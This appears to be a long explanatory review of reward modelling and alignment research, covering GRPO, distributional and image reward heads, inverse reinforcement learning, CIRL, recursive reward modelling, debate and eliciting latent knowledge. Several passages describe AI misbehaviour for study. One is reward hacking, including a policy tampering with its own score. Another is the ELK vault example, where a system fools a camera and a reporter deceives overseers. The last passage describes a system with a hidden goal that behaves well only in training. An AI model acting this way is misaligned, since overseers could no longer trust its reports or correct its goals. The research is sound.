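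Reasoning also introduced some errors. On JudgeBench, which covers difficult factual and logical questions, it corrected 26% of the verdicts but changed another 18% from right to wrong. The version in the last row reasons only when the first token is uncertain, as it was in about 61% of cases. This cut the average time by 27%, but only by 10% on JudgeBench, where most cases were hard. About 4% of the verdicts that this version gave without reasoning were wrong, even though the model was confident in them.

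Even when the judge writes out its reasoning, its performance seems to depend on first-token training. When Wu's team skipped that training for a 4-billion-parameter version, its JudgeBench score with written reasoning was 55.1 instead of 69.4, and it often failed to reach a verdict.

### Answer keys and tests

The reward can come from a simple rule when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has to pass a set of tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training used one rule for accuracy and another for the format of the answer. Such a reward needs no network and no training on human comparisons. It takes little compute and does not depend on tone or length.

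The pretrained model still matters, because it is the policy. DeepSeek-R1's training used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares every reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The policy therefore has to solve some problems by chance before this training can improve it. The Atari policy had a similar difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge,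 where it needed demonstrations to reach the first key.

The rule also doesn't show which step of a long solution was wrong. Pan and colleagues list this sparse reward as one of the method's main limits, along with a loss of variety in the policy's answers and the fact that each rule works only for its own kind of task. Rules have taken over much of the training in mathematics and programming, but developers of general chatbots still need a learned reward for most of what people ask, because requests such as writing a letter of condolence have no answer key.

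### Heads with more than one number

People can disagree about an answer for good reasons, but a scalar head can't represent their disagreement. Suppose 60 out of 100 labelers slightly prefer a blunt answer, while the other 40 find it hurtful and much prefer a gentle one. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the blunt answer. If the blunt answer is worth 1 more than the gentle one to each of the 60 and 5 less to each of the 40, the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

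A distributional head outputs a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If each answer's quality is a fixed score r plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability that answer A is better than answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. Other assumptions about the noise give other models.

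Some distributional heads output a mean and a spread, which can describe only a distribution with a single peak. Others output a probability for each of several score ranges, or a set of quantiles, such as the scores that 10%, 50% and 90% of ratings would fall below. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Tsinghua University, replaces the reward head with a small network that works like an image generator but produces ratings, so the distribution's shape doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

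In training, software mixes a known rating with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise. If the rating is 1, the noise is −0.5 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, the network receives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5 and must predict −0.5. The network also receives the backbone's hidden state for the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible ratings, and their average can serve as an ordinary reward. The backbone stays frozen and processes the answer only once, so scoring takes much less compute than writing a critique.

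The diffusion head averaged 66.2 across five benchmarks, while ArmoRM averaged 62.3. ArmoRM is a scalar model trained on the same ratings of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Wang and colleagues took the results for other models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper where available and ran the remaining tests themselves. They conclude that the type of head caused the improvement.

Their own table gives reasons for caution. Well over half of the improvement comes from one benchmark, RMB, and without it the lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.0. They took the frozen backbone from an existing reward model whose original scalar head scored 64.3, so the new head improved on that head by only 1.9 points, despite being trained on different data. A quantile head scored 64.1, but its name indicates a newer version of Llama, so the backbones seem to differ. Skywork's scalar head on Qwen3 scored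 76.9, so a better backbone and better data evidently matter far more than the shape of the output.

The extra information may still be useful. Several people rated each answer in one set from 0 to 4, and their helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of the answers. The diffusion head's ratings formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that people had rated both high and low, but also for 38% of those on which people nearly agreed. The head can therefore detect disagreement, but it often signals it where there is little. When the team dropped the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain ratings, accuracy on helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A scalar reward model could do something similar by skipping pairs with close scores.

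The team also trained the same policy separately on three rewards. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench with the diffusion head, 73.6 with the backbone's original scalar head and 71.5 with ArmoRM.

### From CLIP to vision-language models

Reward models for images have developed in nearly the same way as those for text. Early ones such as PickScore and HPSv2 started from CLIP, an OpenAI network that had learned to match pictures with captions, and predicted a score from its output. Later ones, including VisionReward and HPSv3, use vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) and still produce the score by regression. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) list these alongside newer models that write out their judgement.

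A vision-language model can use more knowledge to judge a picture, such as how many fingers a hand has or how a shadow should fall. But written reasoning is slow, and it makes it harder to adjust the image generator directly from the score. If the score is a smooth function of the pixels, software can calculate how each small change to the picture would affect it and use that to adjust the generator without trial and error.

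Jin and colleagues, from Alibaba and Nankai University, tried to get both advantages. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to reason about a picture and then give a probability to each possible score. Then they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict those probabilities without writing any reasoning. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3.5, 0.5 to 4, and 0.3 to 4.5, the reward is 4.05.

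On the team's internal test set, the large model agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time and the small one 88.6%. In human comparisons, an image generator tuned on the small model's scores had a net preference of 41.3% over one that had received only supervised fine-tuning. If these results hold outside the company, a model that answers in a single pass can keep most of the benefit of written reasoning.

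The project also shows that labelers can have much more guidance than a reward model. The labelers' manual covered four qualities, with five score levels for each and at least 15 example pictures per level. Giving the model those pictures would take about 307,000 tokens per judgement. The contractors who labelled Atari clips also had guidance that the reward model lacked, though less of it.

Jin's team also rejected the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps pushing two scores apart even after their order is right. Their loss instead trains the model to match the gap between the scores people gave. This captures how strong a preference is, which comparisons leave out, as they did in Seaquest.

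### Games and robots

Work on control was slower to change. PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel for teaching simulated robots from human comparisons, still used small reward networks trained from scratch. The "unsupervised pre-training" in its subtitle refers to the policy exploring on its own before anyone gave feedback, and involved no text or photographs.

A practical reason for this was that the reward networks for simulated robots usually received joint positions and speeds, and a language model has learned almost nothing about lists of such numbers. Ibarz's team had a similar problem when they pretrained on photographs for Atari. A pretrained backbone is useful for control only if its input resembles its training data, as camera images do for a vision-language model, or if it was pretrained on the task itself, as in the 2024 video-game experiment.

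Pretrained models are now used in this area too. Wu's survey includes robots and other embodied systems among the applications of learned rewards for language models, and Lambert lists benchmarks for reward models that evaluate software agents, including agents that operate a computer. A pretrained model might still have missed that the simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object, because people were fooled too.

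## What did alignment researchers want from reward learning before language models?

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, who worked together on the 2017 Atari experiments, were also trying to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Atari games were a convenient way to test ideas, but their larger worry was that a capable machine might pursue the wrong objective.

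### The wrong objective

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we need to be certain that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes him and adds an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. If a vacuum robot gets a reward for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A robot that learns badly may never discover this policy, so a mistake in the objective matters more as the optimizer gets better.

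Writing the right objective by hand looked hopeless for anything people care about deeply. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a function that takes any possible world and returns the amount of happiness in it. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, then define the terms in that definition, and so on until only terms the computer already has are left. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses having the machine learn what to value instead, for example from labelled data. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disagrees with Bostrom that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement and counts this view among the flaws in his analysis.

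*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei and Christiano wrote with four colleagues, looked for versions of these worries that researchers could test on existing systems. It treated safety as preventing accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes its definition of an accident, which happens when a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The problems included reward hacking and "scalable oversight", which means training a policy well when people can give it only a little feedback.

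### Inferring the reward from behaviour

People act on their values even when they can't write them down, so a machine might infer those values by watching people. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the observed behaviour is the best possible and looks for the reward it maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward.

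Suppose a commuter can stop at a café or a tea shop each morning and always picks the café. Call the unknown rewards c and t, and let each day's reward count 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. Going to the café every day is worth c + 0.9c + 0.81c + …, which adds up to 10c. Trying the tea shop once and then returning to the café is worth t + 9c. If her behaviour is optimal, then 10c ≥ t + 9c, which simplifies to

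c ≥ t

A larger problem has one such inequality for each action the person could have taken instead, and the possible answers are the rewards that satisfy all of them.

Too many rewards fit the observed behaviour. The commuter's behaviour fits c = 1 and t = 0, but it also fits c = t = 0, in which case she cares about nothing and every choice is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb that prefers rewards that make the observed action beat the alternatives by a wide margin. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin comes from c = 1 and t = −1, which implies that she dislikes tea as much as she likes coffee, although buying coffee is weak evidence of that.

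### A game between a human and a robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two more flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt their reward. The first is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning would start wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise the owner's reward. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody else to do it, and a good teacher would explain the steps and point out the spare beans.

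Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game with two players:

1. Chance draws the human's preferences, θ, from a distribution that both players know.
2. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't.
3. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other one did.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ.

The robot and the human receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ, so the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it. In one example, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

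Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to do this concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
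| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is between 41/92, or about 0.446, and, by symmetry, 51/92. An observer who assumes she is maximizing only the reward from her own turn, as IRL does, would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5.

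The same effect appeared in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. Demonstrations chosen to teach the robot led to better results than demonstrations that collected the most reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should build machines that converge on the right purpose over time, rather than give them a fixed one.

Solving the game exactly takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the more basic objection that somebody still has to supply the distribution over possible preferences, which may be as hard as writing the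 reward. The game also assumes that the human can see θ, but a person who could do that could specify it directly.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

These proposals differ in how much of a person's values the machine has to learn. Christiano distinguished two aims in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* on Arbital. An ambitious value learner works out what you want in the very long run, well enough to carry on after your death or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. A narrow one learns what you are trying to do now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without adding new ones.

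Ambitious value learning needs answers that people don't have, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, or which kinds of creatures matter. Narrow value learning seems much easier. But a sufficiently intelligent machine could make far better long-term plans than its user, and using it only for immediate tasks wastes that ability.

Christiano still thought that narrow value learning would accomplish a lot. People have some clear goals that hardly depend on their deepest values, such as staying in control of their AI systems and understanding the world better, and a machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these. It could also help people deliberate about what they want by catching errors they would recognise as errors. A person who gets good help with many short-term tasks may end up carrying out a sophisticated long-term plan. He added that researchers didn't yet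 understand well how narrow value learning relates to controlling superintelligent systems.

In a separate post, Christiano asked whether the ambitious version would be possible with unlimited data and computing power. He called this the easy goal inference problem. Given a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought the question was wide open.

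The table fully describes what the person will do. A machine that copies it will drive as well as the person and make the same mistakes. To do better, the machine needs a way to identify the mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Christiano wrote that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought", because it determines what a machine should do differently from the person it learned from. Predictive accuracy, the usual test in machine learning, can't help to choose this model, since a perfect prediction includes the errors. Simple assumptions about error may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubted that they would be for designing a city or running a company.

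### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

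For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. So even complete knowledge of the behaviour does not rule out any reward. A machine that picks the wrong reward may do great harm, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that no choice of action can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible.

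In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he has them. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

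Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, and one might expect the truth about Alice to be simpler than some contrived alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three contrived explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
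- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs a program for the behaviour itself plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be run to reproduce it. A sensible explanation would be longer, because it would also have to contain the size of every human bias. In one experiment the paper mentions, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Flipping the sign of the reward in a sensible explanation and making the planner aim for the lowest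 reward also gives another explanation of almost the same length, with opposite values.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived explanations are among the shortest, assuming a reasonable choice of programming language. They conjecture, with good arguments, that the sensible explanation is much longer. Yet people do manage to judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

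### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The reward models in RLHF do produce a definite answer, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the planner in advance. For example, suppose a woman chooses cake over salad 73% of the time. The table shows what her choices imply about g, the reward of cake minus the reward of salad, under five different planners.

| Assumed planner | Probability that she takes cake | Implied g |
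|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | σ(g) | 1 |
| Half as noisy | σ(2g) | 0.5 |
| Drawn to the food at eye level, which is the cake | σ(g + 2) | −1 |
| Tends to choose what she likes less | σ(−g) | −1 |
| Ignores the reward | 0.73 | Anything |

All five predict the same 73%, so watching her for another year at the same counter wouldn't help tell them apart. Moving the salad to eye level might show that position matters, but an observer would still have to decide whether position misleads her or she likes taking what is in front of her. The Bradley–Terry model gives g = 1 because it assumes that her errors are random and that she chooses the better option more often than not.

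"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. This protects a reward model from careless mistakes, but not from habits that labelers share, because the loss treats those as preferences. In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019), for example, labelers rewarded summaries that copied from the source text.

Later work has made clear that the remaining uncertainty about a reward is manageable once we assume how an agent turns its reward into choices. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed how to recover a reward, up to a constant, by watching an agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. Their result assumes that the agent's choices are random in a particular way, which for a single choice between two options is the logistic formula of Bradley and Terry.

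### Reward modelling as a research plan

Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed aligning one agent with one user on the task at hand, a more modest aim than learning all of a person's values. They left aside whose preferences should count. Their plan kept the reward model (the "What?") separate from the policy (the "How?"), as in the Atari experiments.

The separation has practical advantages. The user only has to judge results, as a spectator can tell who won a game of Go without knowing which move decided it. Researchers can test the reward model on its own to find out whether a failure comes from the objective or from the policy's attempt to reach it. They can also switch to a better learning algorithm and keep the reward.

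Asking for judgements also avoids some of the problems with IRL. It is much easier for a person who wants coffee at eight every morning to say so than to make it for several days while a robot watches. The planner problem remains, however, because judging is also a form of human behaviour, and people judge with biases. Leike and colleagues assume that a machine can learn users' intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that most humans can.

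They also assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Their supporting example is the puzzle that Razin's team later used, where checking a route is easy and finding one is hard. But some results are too long or too technical for an unaided person to judge. For these they proposed recursive reward modelling:

1. Train a first agent, with ordinary reward modelling, on tasks that help a person evaluate something.
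2. Use that agent to help the person judge the work of a second, more capable agent, and train the second agent on those judgements.
3. Use the second agent to help evaluate a third, and so on.

Without help, for example, a user training an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read every draft. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, and each of these is easier than writing the book. The person's share of the work shrinks at every level. The writing agent may do anything with an aspect of the novel that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues also didn't know whether small errors in one agent would grow into larger errors in the next.

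They listed five challenges and stressed that success was not guaranteed.

| Challenge | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | An accurate reward model may need more labels than anyone can afford. |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model has to score situations that the policy has never visited. |
| Reward hacking | The policy finds a loophole in the process that determines its reward. |
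| Unacceptable outcomes | One mistake may be too costly, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the policy fails to learn what it asks for. |

Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into gaming, where the reward model scores bad behaviour too highly, and tampering, where the policy interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, players can run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario World, so a policy could in theory set its own score. Better software should prevent tampering, but preventing gaming requires a better reward model. They called gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", though they were somewhat reassured by successes in Atari and other simulations. Later experiments by Gao's team confirmed their concern.

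### Why the next step was language

For the first challenge, Leike and colleagues suggested using what people have already written and filmed. They estimated that labelling every film over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours of footage, would cost around $50 million. They mentioned unsupervised pretraining, which needs no labels, as an alternative. They also guessed that an agent that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation would need much less feedback than one learning them from scratch.

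Language also appealed to alignment researchers because people naturally give feedback in it, and because one reward model could handle many tasks if it received each task as a written instruction. They even hoped that if the training data covered the space of possible paragraphs densely enough, a reward model would rarely encounter unfamiliar input. That was too optimistic, because strong optimization can lead a policy to find the gaps in that coverage.

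Ziegler and colleagues moved from simulations to text in 2019 partly because "complex information about values is often expressed in natural language". A person can explain in a sentence why a summary is misleading, but honesty hardly comes up when training a simulated robot to move. They also noted that several proposals for supervising more capable systems need the machine to talk to the person who judges it. Besides recursive reward modelling, they cited debate and amplification, both from 2018.

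In debate, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two copies of a model argue about a question in short turns, and a person reads the transcript and picks the one that made the most true and useful statements. The hope is that lying is harder than telling the truth when an opponent can point out the lie. Leike and colleagues report that the first experiments used images of handwritten digits, and debaters improved the accuracy of a classifier that could see only a few pixels. They asked whether lying would still be harder when the facts are not easily checked, and whether people could judge debaters much more persuasive than themselves.

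Amplification breaks a hard question into easier ones. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, a model could first estimate how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long a pineapple keeps. It would answer each of these questions in the same way and combine the results. A second model can then learn to give the final answer directly and replace the first model in the next round.

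Irving and Christiano were both on Ziegler's team. Debate and amplification needed a policy that could use language, not just move a joystick, and nobody could write a formula for deciding who won an argument. The team also had a more ordinary reason to learn rewards, since many language tasks had too few good examples to imitate and no formula that measured quality well.

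## How did pretrained models change the argument about human values?

Bostrom's programmer had to define happiness in code because the machine started without any concept of it. People write constantly about what they like, resent and forgive, so a pretrained language model that predicts their writing well has a lot of information about their judgements before anyone labels any examples. Around 2020, some alignment researchers therefore turned from trying to teach an untrained network what people want to trying to find that information in a pretrained one and get a system to act on it.

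### Values inside a predictor

John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, asks what it would mean for a network to have learned human values. He imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere. But nobody could give those values to an AI system as a target, because nobody could say which of the simulation's numbers represent them. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains every tree, but nothing in it is labeled "tree".

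Real networks can't track molecules, and they seem to organise what they learn more usefully. Some networks trained only to predict contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that becomes active in response to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. An oak's leaf shape, unlike the exact position of one of its cells, helps predict what oaks in other woods are like. A network with limited capacity needs summaries like this to predict much.

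Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. He later put the chance at 85% or more for the things people care about, such as trees and other people, but was less sure about the values themselves.

Suppose developers then train a second network on human labels and let it use the first one. The labels are only a rough proxy for what people value. If they are noisy enough, the second network might fit them best by using the first network's existing representation of human values, without learning how people produced the labels. The labels would have to be good enough to pick out the right representation but too poor for the network to learn the labelling process. Wentworth gave this a 10–20% chance if the first step succeeds, and warned that there may be no level of label quality that meets both conditions. Multiplying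 by the 70% chance of the first step gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%.

A reward head on a pretrained backbone has nearly this structure, so the 2019 experiments on GPT-2 are some evidence about the window. The reward model for cheerful prose apparently picked up a quality that GPT-2 already represented. The reward model for summaries instead learned that labelers like copied sentences, which is a fact about the labeling process.

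### What the values refer to

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes a difficulty that would remain even with a perfectly rational person and unlimited labels. People care about things they never observe. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether the friend is.

In his model, a person has a utility function u(X), where X stands for the things they believe exist, such as trees and other people's feelings. They never see X directly, so they choose the action with the highest expected utility, given the evidence they have. Suppose u is 1 if the people in a distant town are happy and 0 if they aren't, and a photograph of smiling faces makes an observer 95% sure they are happy. The observer rates that world at 0.95. If the smiles are forced and the people are unhappy, the world's true value to the observer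 is 0, but the rating is still 0.95. An AI system trained on such ratings can raise them by making people happier or by producing more convincing photographs.

In Wentworth's own, grimmer example, a person ranks possible worlds from pictures shown by an AI system. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include mass graves, but can't object to a genocide that no picture shows. The system may learn that people want genocides kept out of the news rather than prevented.

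Telling the system to use the real X doesn't solve the problem, because X belongs to the person's picture of the world, which may be wrong. If somebody values the happiness of ghosts, nothing in reality corresponds to that part of their utility function. A system that adopts the person's mistaken picture will predict badly, but one that uses its own may have no equivalent of the things the person cares about. Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time, and posts about open problems in the field still linked to it in August 2026.

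### Getting better advice out of GPT-3

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a more practical version of the problem in 2021. GPT-3 was trained on a huge amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could perhaps give better health advice than a stranger on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a medical question is a random internet user's reply. The challenge was to get the best advice GPT-3 could give, using feedback from people who had less medical knowledge than the model.

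She suggested starting with tasks where the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, an approach called sandwiching. For translation between English and French, researchers would first train a model with feedback from people fluent in both languages. Then they would try to reach the same quality with feedback from people who speak only one, perhaps by splitting up the work or by having other models explain unfamiliar phrases. The fluent speakers could then check whether the method worked, which addresses the objection that feedback from people who can't judge the work teaches a model to produce work that looks good to them.

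Cotra named the 2020 summarization project as the closest existing work, although its labelers could mostly judge the summaries themselves. She wanted researchers to use existing models rather than build larger ones, because the aim was to draw out abilities the models already had. She later said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

### The reporter and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers the case where nobody can check the answers, even afterwards. In its example, an AI system controls the machinery of an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge whether predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video scores well.

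A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing it in place, and people would rate that video highly. The predictor can forecast the video correctly only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. This information about the theft is called latent knowledge, and eliciting it means getting it out of the predictor.

The obvious method is to give the predictor a second head, called the reporter, and train that head to answer questions. People can't label the difficult cases, so they label only easy ones and hope the reporter will also answer the difficult ones truthfully. But at least two reporters would give the right answers in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal information into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

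| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training data from the first two rows can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people answer 10,000 training questions and get 50 wrong, the human simulator reproduces those 50 wrong labels, while the direct translator contradicts them and so has a higher loss.

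An ordinary reward head can use any information in the backbone's final hidden state, including, perhaps, signs that a summary is false. Training on labelers' choices encourages it to use those signs only where the labelers noticed the falsehood. If a convincing error fools them, the loss favours a head that scores the summary as if it were accurate.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method, and another describes a possible predictor for which it fails. In their main example, the predictor records what is at every point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". Converting between the two is easy here, but the developers of a real system might not know what its internal terms mean. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement from Christiano's Alignment Research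 Center, calls this mapping the core difficulty.

The center also offered prizes for new ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters for giving more varied answers, because the direct translator can answer differently even when two videos look the same. According to *ELK prize results*, a dishonest reporter could defeat this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and giving varied answers that are all consistent with the video.

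The 2021 report was optimistic about making significant progress within a year. EleutherAI, a research group, later studied the problem experimentally. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still describes the problem as open and notes that the usual method is some version of asking the model what it thinks.

### Does GPT-4 make values easier to specify?

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make some of the most pessimistic alignment researchers more hopeful. He meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment since long before language models.

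The dispute involves three things that are easy to confuse. A system can understand what people value, meaning that it predicts their judgements. Its developers can have a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, which Barnett calls solving value specification. The system can also care about what people value, meaning that its actions aim at the outcomes people would score highly.

Barnett argues that MIRI had presented specifying human values as a difficult problem in its own right, and that GPT-4 comes close to solving it at the level of an average person. Developers can ask the model whether an outcome is good and get a usable answer. He adds that GPT-4 generally does what its users mean, even when their literal words would allow something else. He accepts that MIRI always expected a very capable AI to understand people, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

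For the historical claim he relies on MIRI's own writing:

- Yudkowsky's essay on wishes describes somebody asking a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. The essay explains that the wish left out most of what the person wanted.
- Soares wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task".
- In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he listed was that Mickey's objective left out things Mickey cares about.

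In the discussion under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He said the difficulty was getting a target into the system's preferences, and the complexity of human values mattered because it made the target larger. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but don't make that more likely.

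The written record also supports him. Soares pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, which warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. Barnett is right that MIRI described specification as hard, but MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which he himself quotes, also says it isn't enough for a system to work out the intended goals. The early texts therefore seem to treat specification and motivation as two problems, though their emphasis varies.

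Soares also disputed that GPT-4 had solved specification. He said that knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour is far from identifying what is worth optimizing with great power, and that small flaws in a model's picture of how people reason could lead to large differences in the result. He thought a good solution would probably be indirect, such as having the machine work out what people would want after careful thought. On that assumption, he didn't consider specification especially hard, and he thought most of the difficulty was in getting the machine to pursue any chosen goal at all.

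The two sides also disagree about what counts as a person's values. Barnett takes them to be roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI takes them to be closer to what people would conclude after much more reflection, which no existing text records.

### Would training instil the right preferences?

Bensinger gave a reason to expect understanding to come more easily than caring. Reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A bad model of chemistry leads to failed experiments, and fixing the reasoning behind it tends to help with economics too. Caring less about people doesn't make a system worse at chemistry, so improving its general abilities doesn't push it toward good values.

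Another commenter objected that developers choose the loss and can make it penalize bad conduct as heavily as bad predictions, for example by having half of the training examples test whether the model treats people well. As the model improves, feedback can also correct subtler errors, such as a rule against lying that makes no exception for protecting someone from a murderer.

Bensinger answered with the example of a system that developers train to fill the universe with diamonds. The system might instead acquire the goal of computing digits of pi, and the belief that making diamonds for its developers will help it do so. It would then behave exactly as the developers want during training, so its loss would be the same as that of a system that values diamonds. The reporter problem is similar, but concerns a system's answers rather than its goals.

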